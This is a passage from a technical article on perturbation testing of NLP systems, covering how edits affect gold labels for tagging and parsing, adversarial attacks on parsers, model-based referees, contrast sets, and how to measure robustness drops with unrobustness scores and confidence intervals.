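| Dependency parsing | a word and everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly | relation between that word and its head |

The algorithm picks a random part of a sentence, replaces it with a part from the original data that has the same label, and adds the new sentence to the dataset. It repeats this until the dataset is large enough.

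In "They restored the small museum.", for example, the object of "restored" is "the small museum". In "Jane Doe visited Paris.", the object of "visited" is "Paris", so the program can exchange the two. The result is "Jane Doe visited the small museum.", with heads 3 1 0 6 6 3 3. "The" and "small" still depend on "museum", and "museum" depends on "visited" as its object. The program only had to renumber the heads and needed no rule for the new words, because annotators had already labelled them in the other sentence. It also copies the entity tags with the words, so the location tag on "Paris" disappears and the new words are tagged O.

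Shi and colleagues devised the method to enlarge training sets, and it helped most where data was scarce. A parser trained on 100 sentences reached an LAS of 63.1, and adding 50 times as many generated sentences raised this to 68.5. With 1,000 original sentences, LAS rose from 83.1 to 84.2. With the full training set, it stayed at 95.2.

Shi and colleagues trained part-of-speech taggers on five small treebanks, which are collections of parsed sentences. Average accuracy was 92.4% without extra data, 93.0% with extra sentences made by substructure substitution, and 87.1% with extra sentences made by hiding a random word and letting a language model fill the gap. They suggest that their own examples may be closer to the original data. Wrong tags are another likely cause of the difference, because the language model can replace a noun with another part of speech while the old tag stays.

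Unlike name swaps and typing errors, the method could change a sentence's length and structure while still using labels that come from people. If the new parts come from the parser's training data, the test shows whether the parser can handle familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations. If they come from another kind of text, it shows how well the parser handles new material inside a familiar sentence.

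The training procedure would need some changes before it could be used for testing. It draws from the growing dataset, so it can edit the same sentence several times. In a test, each altered sentence should differ from one original by one substitution, so that the tester can compare the pair. Shi and colleagues also accept generated sentences that are ungrammatical or make no sense. For example, "she" and "the children" can both be subjects, so a swap can produce "The children visits Paris." A parser might fail on that sentence because of the agreement error, which the tester didn't intend to test. Requiring the swapped phrases to match in grammatical number as well as relation would prevent this error, but a person should still read a sample of the results.

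### What each edit requires

The table sets out which labels need attention after each kind of edit.

| Edit | Entity tags | Parts of speech | Parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edit inside a word | none | none | none |
| Synonym, one word for one | none, if names are left alone | check finer tags and lemma | none, if the new word takes the same kinds of dependents |
| Entity swap | rebuild the span | label each new word | attach the new words, renumber all heads, redirect heads that pointed into the old name |
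| Token swap | move with the words, and keep names whole | move with the words | move with the words, then renumber all heads |
| Insertion | O, or extend the span if the word is inside a name | label the new word | choose its head and relation, renumber all heads |
| Deletion | remove the tag, and turn I- into B- if the name lost its first word | remove the tag | remove the label, reattach any dependents, renumber all heads |

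A character edit can also add or remove a space. Augmenty has a function that inserts a space inside a word, such as changing "character" to "chara cter", and leaves the gold tokens unchanged. The labels then need no correction, but the scorer has to match tokens by their characters.

### Labels that come from a model

All these methods carry existing labels over to a new text, so the new labels can only be as good as the original ones. As Enevoldsen notes, the annotations in a spaCy document may come from people or from a trained model. The library treats both the same way. Augmenty's demonstration runs spaCy's English model on "Augmenty is a great tool for text augmentation", and the model labels "Augmenty" as a GPE, the type for countries, cities and states. The augmenter then replaces the name with "spaCy Universe", which inherits the wrong type. This doesn't matter in a demonstration,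 but in a test it would make the gold label wrong.

If the tester then scores the same model, the test is circular because it measures whether the model agrees with itself. Suppose a model labels a text with 100 names, finds them all, and gets the type right for 90. Its F1 against its own labels is 100. A perfect system's F1 is only 90, because it disagrees with the ten mistakes. A third system, trained on the same data as the first, might get the same 90 right and repeat eight of the ten mistakes. It would score 98 and seem better than the perfect system.

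The circularity can also arise when a model's predictions determine what is edited. TextAttack's name-changing transformation replaces only names that a recogniser has found with a confidence above a threshold, 0.7 by default, so names that the recogniser misses stay unchanged. Augmenty's demonstration of entity swaps has the same limitation. The augmenter was set to replace every organisation, but "Explosion" stayed in the text, presumably because the model hadn't marked it as an organisation.

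A test that scores only the edited names starts with names the recogniser already found, so recall on them is 100% before the edit. A recogniser that normally finds 80% of names will probably miss some of the replacements, even ordinary ones, and this will look like a loss of robustness.

Language models can also write the text and the labels at once. *DAGA* (2020), short for "data augmentation with a generation approach", produces training data for tagging tasks in languages with few resources. It turns labelled sentences into plain sequences that contain both the words and their tags, trains a language model on them, and uses the model to generate new sequences. The tags stay aligned with the words because the model produces them together, but nobody has checked that the tags are right. Some wrong labels may be tolerable in training data if the trained system still improves, but in a test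 set they lower the scores of systems that answer correctly.

The best remedy is to start from a corpus that people have annotated. Augmenty's introduction shows how to do this with DaNE, a Danish treebank with added entity labels. Tokens that survive the edit then keep their human labels, and only new tokens get labels from a rule. A tester who has only model-made labels can still report the score as a measure of consistency, meaning how often a system's output stays the same after the edit. Measuring accuracy requires people to label at least the altered texts, as Otmakhova and colleagues' four annotators did without seeing the original labels.

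## When does a change to the text change the correct answer?

Joint augmentation keeps each label attached to the right token, but an edit can make that label wrong. If "yesterday" replaces "Paris" in "Jane Doe visited Paris.", the sentence still has five tokens and every label stays in place, but the location label is wrong for "yesterday", so the edit is label-changing. After a label-preserving edit, every remaining token and every one-for-one replacement has the same correct label as before, so the tester can reuse the old gold labels.

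It is tempting to assume that an edit preserves the labels if it preserves the meaning. For token labels, neither implies the other.

| Edit | Meaning | Token labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Jane Doe visited Paris." to "Jane Doe toured Paris." | about the same | the same |
| "Jane Doe visited Paris." to "Jane Doe hated Paris." | different | the same |
| "She is asleep." to "She is sleeping." | about the same | different: an adjective becomes a verb, and "is" becomes its auxiliary |
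| "Jane Doe visited Paris." to "Jane Doe visited yesterday." | different | different: the location and the object are gone |

The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) also distinguishes edits that change a text's meaning from edits that change its label. It cites a study of common text edits in which many that were supposed to preserve the label changed it or made human raters disagree.

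### Synonyms with the wrong sense

The synonym demonstration in Augmenty's guide, which changed "developed" to "build_up", also changed "made" to "make_up" and "tool" to "creature". The output describes the library as "a grand creature for augmentation" that "is make_up". A tagger that correctly recognised "make_up" as a base form would be marked wrong on the finer tag, because the label still describes "made". Replacing "tool" with "creature" makes the sentence nonsensical, but both words are singular nouns, so that change leaves every token label correct.

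The company Explosion, which became "Plosion", is a harder case. A company name has no synonym, so the program looked up the common noun and found a phonetics term for the burst of air in a consonant such as "p". A reader would probably still guess that "Plosion" is an organisation, because it is capitalised and follows the words "by" and "build_up", but the label now depends on that guess. If a recogniser misses the name, the tester learns how it handles unknown companies rather than synonyms.

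These errors arise because WordNet groups words by sense, and a word can have many senses. "Tool" and "creature", for example, share the sense of a person whom others use for their own ends. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how often an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet picks one from the wrong sense. In their example, a review says "I highly recommend it". "Commend" fits there, but "urge", which belongs to another sense of "recommend", does not. Of 26,600 words that the attack replaced in news articles, 20.2% were replaced with a synonym in the right sense, 75.4% with one in a wrong sense, and 3.8% with a different form of the same word, such as a noun for a verb.

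Those figures are compatible with the human evaluations that *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) cites, in which synonym attacks usually kept the original meaning and label, because the evaluations and the attack concern labels for whole texts. An article about football is still about football after several badly chosen synonyms. Token labels change more easily, and replacing a verb with a noun, which hardly affects the topic, is the worst case for a tagger. Attacks can also introduce grammatical errors. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), a grammar checker found 39% more errors in the altered texts than in the originals. A film review with a grammatical error still has a sentiment, but the sentence containing the error may have no agreed parse.

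### Typing errors that make another word

A keystroke error usually produces a non-word such as "Psris", and the reader works out what the writer meant. Sometimes it produces a different word. In DaCy's sample with errors in 15% of characters, "mener" (thinks) becomes "mejer" (mows), which is still a verb. "Den" (the) becomes "sen" (late), which is an adjective, but its gold label is still determiner.

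On a standard keyboard "i" is next to "o", so a typo can turn "The city was hot." into "The city was hit." Both are ordinary sentences with five tokens. In the second, "hit" is a verb and "was" is its auxiliary, so a perfect tagger scores 4 out of 5 against the old labels.

The tester has to decide whether the gold labels describe the text the writer intended or the text on the page. For "Psris" the labels are the same either way. For "The city was hit." they differ, and no reader could recover the intended word from the sentence alone, so scoring against the intended text would penalize a system for a correct interpretation. One remedy is to discard any error that spells a dictionary word, but the test then leaves out a kind of mistake that people make.

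### Names that belong to two types

An entity swap is meant to replace a name with another of the same type, but a name can have more than one type. If a tester draws "Jordan" from a list of countries and produces "Jane Doe visited Jordan.", Jordan could be a country or a friend. In "Jane Doe flew to Jordan.", the country is the only plausible reading. The correct label therefore depends on the sentence as well as the list.

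A sentence can also rule out the type of entity on the replacement list. In one of Augmenty's demonstrations, the augmenter was set to replace organisations, and it replaced "Augmenty" and "SpaCy", which are software. If the list had contained "Red Cross", the output would have begun "Red Cross is a wonderful tool", where the list supports the label "organisation" but the sentence supports "product".

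People disagree about such cases as well. When Otmakhova and colleagues asked annotators to mark the names in altered Wikipedia sentences and assign each one of eight types, a majority agreed in 59% to 67% of the texts, depending on the kind of edit. When the task was to decide whom a pronoun refers to, the figures were 79% and 91%. Testers can avoid much of this disagreement by keeping ambiguous names off their lists.

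### When nobody has the new parse

Parses are the labels most easily changed by an edit, because replacing one word can change the heads of several others. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the example "I am a writer". A one-word attack might change "am" to "fires", which is ungrammatical. Correcting the verb to "fire" does not restore the old parse, because under Universal Dependencies the root is "writer" in the original sentence and "fire" in the new one.

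| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | I | am | a | writer |
| Heads | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Altered | I | fire | a | writer |
| Heads | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In the original sentence, "writer" is the root and the other three words depend on it. In the altered sentence, "fire" is the root and "writer" is its object. Only "a" keeps its head, so a parser that analyzed the altered sentence perfectly would have an unlabeled attachment score (UAS) of 1 in 4 against the original tree.

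The usual attack on a neural network calculates which small change to the input would most increase the error on the correct answer, makes that change and repeats. When changing a sentence can also change its correct parse tree, the attacker no longer knows the correct tree after one step, so they can't calculate the next.

Han and colleagues used two other parsers as a stand-in for the missing gold tree. Call the parser under attack A and the reference parsers B and C. If B and C, which work in different ways, produce the same tree for a new sentence, the tree is probably right, and A is probably wrong if it disagrees. The score of a sentence s is

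score(s) = − f(A, B) − f(A, C) + f(B, C),

where f compares the trees that two parsers give it. Han and colleagues describe f as measuring the difference between trees, but the formula rewards the intended sentences only if f is higher for trees that are more alike. Suppose f is the share of heads on which two parsers agree. If B and C agree on every head and A agrees with each of them on 40%, the score is −0.4 − 0.4 + 1 = 0.2. If all three agree completely, it is −1. If each pair agrees on only 40%, it is −0.4, because the sentence has confused everyone and is poor evidence against A.

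They then trained a text generator to rewrite sentences to get a high score, with extra rewards for fluency and for staying close to the original meaning. The generator could change a sentence's length and structure. For comparison, they ran a simple attack that swaps single words. They did the same for part-of-speech taggers. One rewrite turned "Stocks kept falling." into "But stocks went falling", and the tagger labeled "But" a proper noun.

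Han and colleagues measured success on the sentences where B and C agreed, counting A's disagreements with them as errors. They also had people with linguistic training annotate 50 of the generated sentences. The figures in the table are percentages.

| System and attack | Wrong tokens, by stand-in | Wrong tokens, by people | Sentences with an error, by stand-in | Sentences with an error, by people |
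|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser, generator | 24.1 | 18.3 | 89.0 | 72 |
| Parser, word swaps | 11.5 | 10.8 | 67.4 | 64 |
| Tagger, generator | 14.5 | 8.1 | 89.0 | 52 |
| Tagger, word swaps | 6.5 | 1.8 | 71.6 | 16 |

The generator is the more damaging attack by both measures, so the stand-in was good enough to compare the two attacks, but not to estimate how often the parser fails. It overstated the parser's token errors by about a third and the tagger's by about four fifths. With 50 sentences, a rate of 72% has a margin of roughly 12 points either way, so chance alone doesn't explain the gap between that and 89%. The true gap may be wider, because the annotators could see the trees from B and C, which probably drew their judgements towards the stand-in. The comparison is inexact, though, because the automatic measure leaves out every sentence on which B and C disagree.

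The stand-in did better on ordinary text. On the unaltered test sentences, it marked 4.6% of the parser's heads wrong, about the same as the parser's error rate against human annotation. It probably became less reliable on the new sentences because the generator was rewarded whenever B and C agreed against A, even when B and C shared a mistake. Training an attack against a stand-in therefore finds the stand-in's errors as well as the victim's. That can't be the whole explanation, because the word swaps involved no such training and the gap for the tagger was still large. The reference taggers may also be worse at odd text.

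The choice of references matters too. When B and C were the same type of parser as A, trained from different random starting points, the people found only 11.4% of tokens wrong, because the generator had little disagreement to learn from. Errors in the stand-in do less harm in training data. Adding 2,000 generated sentences, labelled with the trees on which B and C agreed, raised A's UAS on ordinary text slightly, from 95.42 to 95.63.

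### Language models as referees

Recent studies use language models in the role of B and C. In *DecisionRobust* (2026), two outside models answer each altered task without seeing the reference answer, and both must arrive at it. Human reviewers then decide on every altered text. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) used a panel of three models from different families and kept a rewritten reasoning problem only if each model's majority answer matched the original answer. The panel confirmed 88.2% of rephrased problems, 82.1% of those with distracting material, 77.3% of those with new names, and 74.1% of those moved to another subject. No type of rewrite reached the 90% target set in advance.

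However, the panel may reject a rewrite either because the edit changed the answer or because the panel's models are not robust to that edit. Removing both kinds leaves a test set of rewrites that models already handle well, so any model tested on it will seem more robust than it is. Han and colleagues' stand-in had the opposite effect, making the parser seem too fragile. Human review can help tell the two kinds of rejection apart.

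Other studies use a model to judge the edit itself, and the result depends on what it has to judge. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a tool that applies one edit at a time, used a model to judge whether two versions of a text mean the same. The model judged the meaning unchanged for every formatting edit but for only 74% of word-level edits, which include typing errors, synonyms and dropped words. *Brittlebench* (2026) used a model to judge whether the original answer could still be reached, and found only five failures in 2,400 altered questions. Most of the difference probably comes from the different edits and texts, but *Brittlebench*'s test is also easier to pass, because a question can lose much of its meaning and keep its answer. The five failures came from small edits to important wording, such as splitting the phrase "greater than" or deleting "of" or "to".

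Neither question suits a tagger or a parser. A judge would be right to say that "She is asleep." and "She is sleeping." mean the same, but the old tags would be wrong because "asleep" is an adjective and "sleeping" is a verb. For token labels, researchers have to ask the judge whether the labels themselves are still correct.

### Changing the answer on purpose

A system can also be too stable. *Balanced Adversarial Training* calls an example "fickle" if a model changes its answer although the correct answer has stayed the same, and "obstinate" if the model keeps its answer although the correct one has changed. A test with only label-preserving edits can't detect the second kind of error. A program that labeled every review "positive" would pass it. Training a model to ignore edits may make the problem worse. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) cites a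 finding that models trained on adversarial examples were vulnerable to obstinate ones.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that experts make small edits to test examples, usually changing the correct answer, and write the new answer. Each original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets all of them right. The experts don't look at any model's output while editing, so the set isn't tailored to one model's weaknesses.

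One of the ten datasets they treated this way was for parsing, where the change affected what a prepositional phrase attaches to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase attaches to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it attaches to "demanded". Joint augmentation would get this wrong if "great urgency" replaced "local US commanders". Its rule gives the new head word the old one's head, so it would attach "urgency" to "talks". The tree would be valid and pass every automatic check but give the wrong reading, so a person has to supply the new attachment.

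An annotator made 150 such pairs, half in each direction. Gardner and colleagues then tested a strong parser on these attachments. It got 97 of the original sentences right (64.7%), 69 of the altered ones (46.0%), and both sentences in 26 pairs (17.3%). So it got exactly one sentence right in 114 of the 150 pairs. The two sentences of a pair need opposite attachments, so a parser that looks at "demanded talks with" and makes the same choice whatever comes next would get exactly one of them right.

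The original examples were already difficult for the parser, which attached 64.7% of the ambiguous prepositions correctly, compared with 78.95% of all prepositions in the original data. Gardner and colleagues found that people did nearly as well on the altered examples as on the originals in four other datasets, but they did not run this check for parsing, so there is no human score to compare with the 46.0%. Even high consistency would not prove that a parser handles the ambiguity, because no annotator can write every possible variant.

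The main drawback is labour. Annotators spent one to three minutes per edit on most datasets, but 10 to 15 on parsing, because few sentences could be altered in the desired way, the new phrase had to sound natural, and the annotator had to relabel part of the sentence. At that rate, 150 parsing examples take 25 to 38 hours.

### Having people relabel the altered text

If an edit might change the correct answer, people need to judge whether it does. Otmakhova and colleagues used a careful procedure for this. They first automatically filtered out texts that had changed too much, using edit distance, the number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other.

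For the classification tasks, four paid annotators checked each surviving text in two stages. In the first, they saw the original, the altered version and a description of the intended edit, and judged whether the edit was correct and the text fluent. The researchers mixed in four control questions to catch careless workers and removed anyone who failed more than one. They kept a text only if a majority of annotators approved it. The share kept ranged from 50% for edits in which a strong language model replaced a simple word with a derived one, such as "killed" with "assassinated", to 93% for rewriting in a casual style.

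In the second stage, annotators did the task on the altered text without knowing the original label, so they couldn't simply confirm it the way annotators can when shown the reference parsers' trees. They could also choose an option such as "Not sure", and the researchers dropped texts that received it. The two stages cost 7,233 euros and produced about 1,700 altered texts for each of four tasks.

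A rule can't replace checking the label of each changed text. Adding or changing a negation altered the correct sentiment in 53% of film reviews, so assuming that a negation always reverses the sentiment would be wrong almost as often as assuming that it never does. Swapping two people's roles in a sentence changed whom a pronoun refers to in 82% of cases, but the old label was still correct in nearly a fifth.

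For mathematical problems, the researchers checked the edits themselves and sorted them by whether the answer changed, stayed the same or could no longer be determined. One problem describes a class of 12 boys and 12 girls in which a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on the school team, and asks how many pupils are not. The answer is 17. When an edit changed "are on the team" to "are not on the team", the answer became 7, so they kept the problem with a new label. Rewriting a problem in Singaporean English did not change its answer. In a problem that asks for the number of blue birds in some trees, the edit turned three of the "blue birds" into "sprat birds", using an invented word. The total is 32 if sprat birds are blue and 29 if they aren't, and the text gives no way to tell, so they threw the problem out.

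### When noise leaves no answer

The sprat birds illustrate an objection to many perturbation tests. If the edit destroys the information that the answer depends on, a lower score is not evidence of a weakness in the model, because nobody could have answered. The DaCy paper considers text with its simulated typing errors in 5% of characters still readable, but says that 15% tests the limit of what people or models can be expected to understand.

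Text quickly becomes less legible as the rate of character errors rises. If each character has a 5% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of containing no errors. At a 15% error rate, that chance is 44%. For the 13-letter word "verdenstoppen" (the world's top), it falls from 51% to 12%. In DaCy's 15% sample, the word appears as "gerfenatop0en", with four wrong characters.

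Human raters can judge whether a damaged text still contains its task. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 45 prompts from six language-model benchmarks and added typing errors at three strengths. Two raters compared each version with the original, and a third settled disagreements. A prompt counted as preserved only if it kept both its meaning and the key information for the task. If a fifth of the prompts at some strength failed this check, a model that solved every preserved prompt and failed the rest would appear to lose 20 points, even though it had made no avoidable mistakes.

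The usual advice that tests should stay within what people can read is sound, but what counts as readable depends on the task. In "The bowl had a vibble", another of Otmakhova and colleagues' edits, the invented word has no known meaning but is plainly a noun and the object of "had". The tags and the parse therefore stay the same, whereas the same kind of edit made the bird problem unsolvable. A tester should have people perform the actual task on a sample at each level of noise. A level at which they fail can still serve as a stress test, as Liu and colleagues treat their highest setting, but the drop in performance there does not reflect the model's weakness alone.

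### Keeping the answer after the evidence has gone

The opposite result is harder to interpret. Sometimes a model keeps giving the original answer after an edit removes information a person would need. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) studied this in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They deleted every noun from the test items, then tested eight large language models and some smaller models trained for the task. In earlier experiments of this kind, people found many of the damaged items difficult or impossible to label.

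Their measure is the share of above-chance performance that a system keeps,

R = 100 × (s₂ − c) / (s₁ − c),

where s₁ is the score on clean items, s₂ the score on damaged ones and c the score from guessing. RoBERTa, one of the smaller models, scored 87.8% on a benchmark called MNLI, where guessing gives 33.3%. It kept 72% of its above-chance performance, which means that it still labelled about 72.5% of items correctly without a single noun.

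The systems that answer directly, without a reasoning step, kept 36% to 72% on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI, a benchmark whose writers tried to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned first, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

One explanation is that the models had memorised MNLI from their training data, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no link between signs of such exposure and the share kept. The other is that MNLI contains shortcuts. Its annotators often wrote contradictions with words such as "not" and "never", and a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair reached 54.3% accuracy.

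To separate the two explanations, the researchers built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which no model could have seen. Some items imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, the eight language models kept 50% to 75% on the imitations and 37% to 57% on the items without cues. When the researchers left only nouns and verbs, which removes "not" and "never", the order reversed in all seven models tested this way. They kept 42% to 59% on the imitations and 62% to 74% on the others. This is strong evidence for shortcuts, although a single volunteer labelled most of the new items.

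The edit in these conditions was not label-preserving, because the correct answer to many damaged items became "impossible to say". Keeping the old answer is therefore not robustness in the sense of a perturbation test. A high R shows that the benchmark can be answered without the evidence, but not that the models can't use evidence, since all eight scored between 93% and 98% on the intact items without cues.

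Models can answer without evidence by using prior knowledge as well as shortcuts. On yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance when the supporting passages were removed. The questions contained no shortcut cues, so the models most likely knew the answers already. In name recognition, prior knowledge can settle some cases but not others. If a tester deletes everything but "Paris" from a sentence, a recogniser that still marks a location is using knowledge that most readers share, so the old label is defensible. If only "Jordan" is left, it could be a person or a country, so the old label is a guess and matching it is no evidence of robustness.

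## How should the loss of accuracy be measured?

Once the altered texts have correct labels, a perturbation test produces two scores, A on the clean set and A′ on the perturbed set. The absolute drop is A − A′. The relative drop, (A − A′)/A, is this loss as a share of the clean score.

Absolute and relative drops in accuracy can rank systems differently. Suppose keystroke errors lower one sentiment classifier from 95% to 86% and another from 60% to 52%. The first loses more points (9 against 8), but the second loses a larger share of its score (13.3% against 9.5%). Other comparisons are just as defensible. The first system's error rate nearly triples, from 5% to 14%, while the second's rises by only a fifth, from 40% to 48%. But guessing between "positive" and "negative" gives 50%, so the second system has lost 8 of the 10 points that separated it from guessing. Reporting accuracy before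 and after the perturbation (A and A′), rather than only the drop, lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

### Counting the answers that change

Both kinds of drop compare totals, so gains and losses cancel. If an edit to 100 examples turns 5 right answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right, the drop is zero, although the outcome changed for 10 examples.

Otmakhova and colleagues therefore use an unrobustness score, U. For each example i, let oᵢ be 1 if the model's answer to the original text is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let mᵢ be the same for the modified text. Then

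U = (100 / N) × Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|,

where N is the number of pairs. In the example above, U is 10. If an edit changes the correct answer, mᵢ compares the model's answer with the new label, so a model that changes its answer along with the label adds nothing to U.

They deliberately count improvements. In their view, a model that gets an example right only after someone rewords it is still brittle, because its answer depended on the wording.

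U does not show whether a system's performance improved or declined. Someone deciding whether to use a system on misspelt text wants to know if it will do worse, but a U of 10 could mean a drop of 10 points, no change, or a gain of 10. In the name recognition results, the largest U came from replacing names and places with ones from less-represented regions, and most of the resulting changes in performance were improvements.

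Reporting both the drop and U lets a reader work out how many answers were lost and how many were gained. If b of the N answers went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the drop is 100(b − c)/N and U is 100(b + c)/N. Half the sum of the two figures is the percentage of answers lost, and half of the difference, U minus the drop, is the percentage gained.

For name recognition, oᵢ and mᵢ are F1 scores for single sentences, so U does not count changed answers. If a recogniser finds one of two names in a sentence before the edit and both afterwards, the sentence's F1 rises from 2/3 to 1 and adds 1/3 to the sum. Newly finding the only name in a sentence adds 1. A name therefore counts for less when its sentence contains other names, which is not the case for F1 over the whole test set.

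### Changes that the edit did not cause

A less obvious problem with U is that a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Suppose a model always answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and has an even chance of getting each of the other 10 right. Its accuracy is about 95% on each run, but two runs on identical text will differ in correctness on about 5 examples, so U is about 5 even when the text has not been edited. The random gains and losses mostly cancel in accuracy but add up in U.

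The usual precaution is to set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks the next piece of text, to 0. Otmakhova and colleagues did this for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, but ran GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 at 1, the default for those reasoning models. They don't report U for repeated runs on unmodified text, so there is no baseline to subtract. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 had the highest average U of the five models in name recognition, and some of that may be noise. The higher U can't be a general effect of running at temperature 1, since the same two models had the lowest U on mathematical problems.

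Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical answers. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which hosted models gave different outputs for identical requests, even under settings that should have been deterministic. According to *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), one systematic study found that accuracy varied by up to 15% under such settings.

The remedy is to run the model at least twice on the original texts and at least twice on the modified ones. Suppose the model answers an example correctly with probability p on the original text and q on the modified text, independently each time. The expected contributions to U, as fractions, are:

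- original against modified: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
- original against original: 2p(1 − p)
- modified against modified: 2q(1 − q)

Subtracting the average of the original-against-original and edited-against-edited figures from the original-against-edited figure leaves exactly (p − q)², where p and q are the model's chances of being right on the original and edited text. This is zero only if the edit left those chances unchanged. Subtracting only the original-against-original figure saves a run but gives misleading results for examples on which the model is unsure. If p is 1/2, the original-against-original and original-against-edited figures both have an expected value of 1/2 whatever q is, so even an edit that makes the model fail every time would appear to have no effect.

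*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the same idea to free text, where there may be no right answer. The method takes several outputs for the original prompt and the same number for the altered one. It measures how similar in meaning the original outputs are to each other and to the altered outputs, then calculates the distance between these two sets of similarities. To test whether the distance could be due to chance, the program pools all the outputs, splits them at random into two halves and recalculates the distance, repeating this B times. If n of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the one observed, the p-value is (1 + n)/(1 + B). This is the probability of a distance at least that large if the edit had no effect. The method detects that the outputs have changed, but not whether they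 have become worse, so it complements a measure of accuracy.

Noise between runs is sometimes negligible. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) repeated its whole evaluation three times at a temperature of 0.7. Accuracy varied much less between runs than it fell when people rewrote the questions. But this result is only for accuracy, and U could still have been inflated on the same runs.

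### Scoring only what the edit touched

Suppose 20% of the tokens in a test set lie in altered sentences, and a tagger's accuracy on those sentences falls by 10 points. Its accuracy on the other 80% stays the same, so its accuracy on the whole set falls by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. A reader who sees only the overall figure would underestimate the drop on altered sentences by a factor of five. The same dilution affects U. It also makes perturbations hard to compare, since an edit that applies to most sentences will seem more harmful than an equally damaging edit that applies to few.

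The effect of the altered sentences on overall F1 depends on their share of the names. F1 = 2C/(M + G), where C is the number of correctly marked names, M the number of marked names and G the number of gold names, so the overall score is an average of the scores on each part of the set, weighted by M + G in that part. If the altered sentences contain 20% of the tokens but 40% of the names, a 10-point fall in their F1 lowers the overall F1 by about 4 points.

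When a perturbation changes very few sentences, the measured loss of accuracy can disappear. The Centre for Humanities Computing's *Evaluating Robustness*, a tutorial for the DaCy models and Augmenty, replaces people's names in a Danish test set with the augmenter's level set to 0.1. For both models tested, every score after the replacement matches the baseline to six decimal places, yet the tutorial says that changing names lowers performance for both. The augmenter probably changed very few names, or none. Reporting the number of altered sentences next to each score would have exposed the problem.

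Scoring only the altered sentences and their originals, as Otmakhova and colleagues did, keeps unaltered sentences from distorting the measured loss. Reporting the score on the originals for each perturbation also lets readers see whether one edit applied mainly to easy sentences and another to hard ones.

Dilution can also happen within a sentence. If a typing error in one word of a 20-word sentence affects only that word's tag, accuracy in the sentence falls by at most 5 points. Scoring the edited words separately from their neighbours shows whether the errors spread. In parsing they often do, because a parser that misreads a verb can also attach its subject and object incorrectly.

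### How much of the drop could be chance?

Most perturbations involve random choices, such as which letters to change or which new name to insert, so a second perturbed set made by the same rule will give a somewhat different score. The Centre for Humanities Computing tutorial applied keystroke errors five times at a level of 0.5, and spaCy's small Danish model scored as follows.

| Run | Entity F1 | Part-of-speech accuracy |
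|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 32.7 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 31.9 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 32.1 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 31.3 |
| 5 | 10.3 | 31.6 |
| Mean | 11.0 | 31.9 |
| Standard deviation | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The entity scores vary more, probably because names are much rarer than tokens. The model's F1 on clean text was 64.3, so the randomness hardly matters here. If the drop were only one or two points, a tester who made a single perturbed set could report either a loss or a gain.

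Repeating the perturbation shows how much the result depends on the random edits, but not how much it depends on which sentences happened to be in the test set. A thousand perturbed versions of the same 100 sentences would give a very precise average for those sentences but little information about others. The tester therefore also needs a confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if the test were repeated many times with fresh samples, it would contain the true value in, say, 95% of cases.

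Take a U of 10 from 100 right-or-wrong examples. The Wilson interval for a proportion p is

(p + z²/2N ± z √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For p = 0.1 and N = 100 this gives 5.5 to 17.4, and Otmakhova and colleagues print the same interval for a U of 10 in their pronoun task. On the same number of examples, a model with a U of 6 and one with a U of 14 have overlapping intervals, so a ranking based on such figures is weak.

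The more common formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/N), is less reliable for samples of this size. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small test sets with known true scores. With 100 examples, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when the observed proportion is 0 or 1, because the interval then has no width. Otmakhova and colleagues make this mistake in their tables, which give an interval from 0 to 0 where no answer changed. For 100 examples, the Wilson formula gives 0% to 3.7%.

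A test set often has fewer independent examples than its total count suggests. Bowyer and colleagues show that intervals are too narrow if they ignore that outcomes tend to be correlated for questions that share a passage. Outcomes for tokens in the same sentence are also correlated, since one error can make several labels wrong. A set of 100 sentences with 2,000 tokens should therefore count as 100 observations rather than 2,000.

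The confidence interval for the drop in accuracy should use the pairing between each original example and its changed version. Suppose accuracy on 100 examples falls from 90% to 84% because 8 correct answers become wrong and 2 wrong answers become correct. If the two scores are treated as coming from different examples, the 95% interval for the drop is −3.3 to 15.3 points. The Bonett–Price interval uses the pairs. It adds one to each of the two counts and two to the number of examples, then applies the usual formula for paired data, which gives −0.7 to 12.4 points. This interval is narrower because the 90 examples with the same outcome both times no longer add noise.

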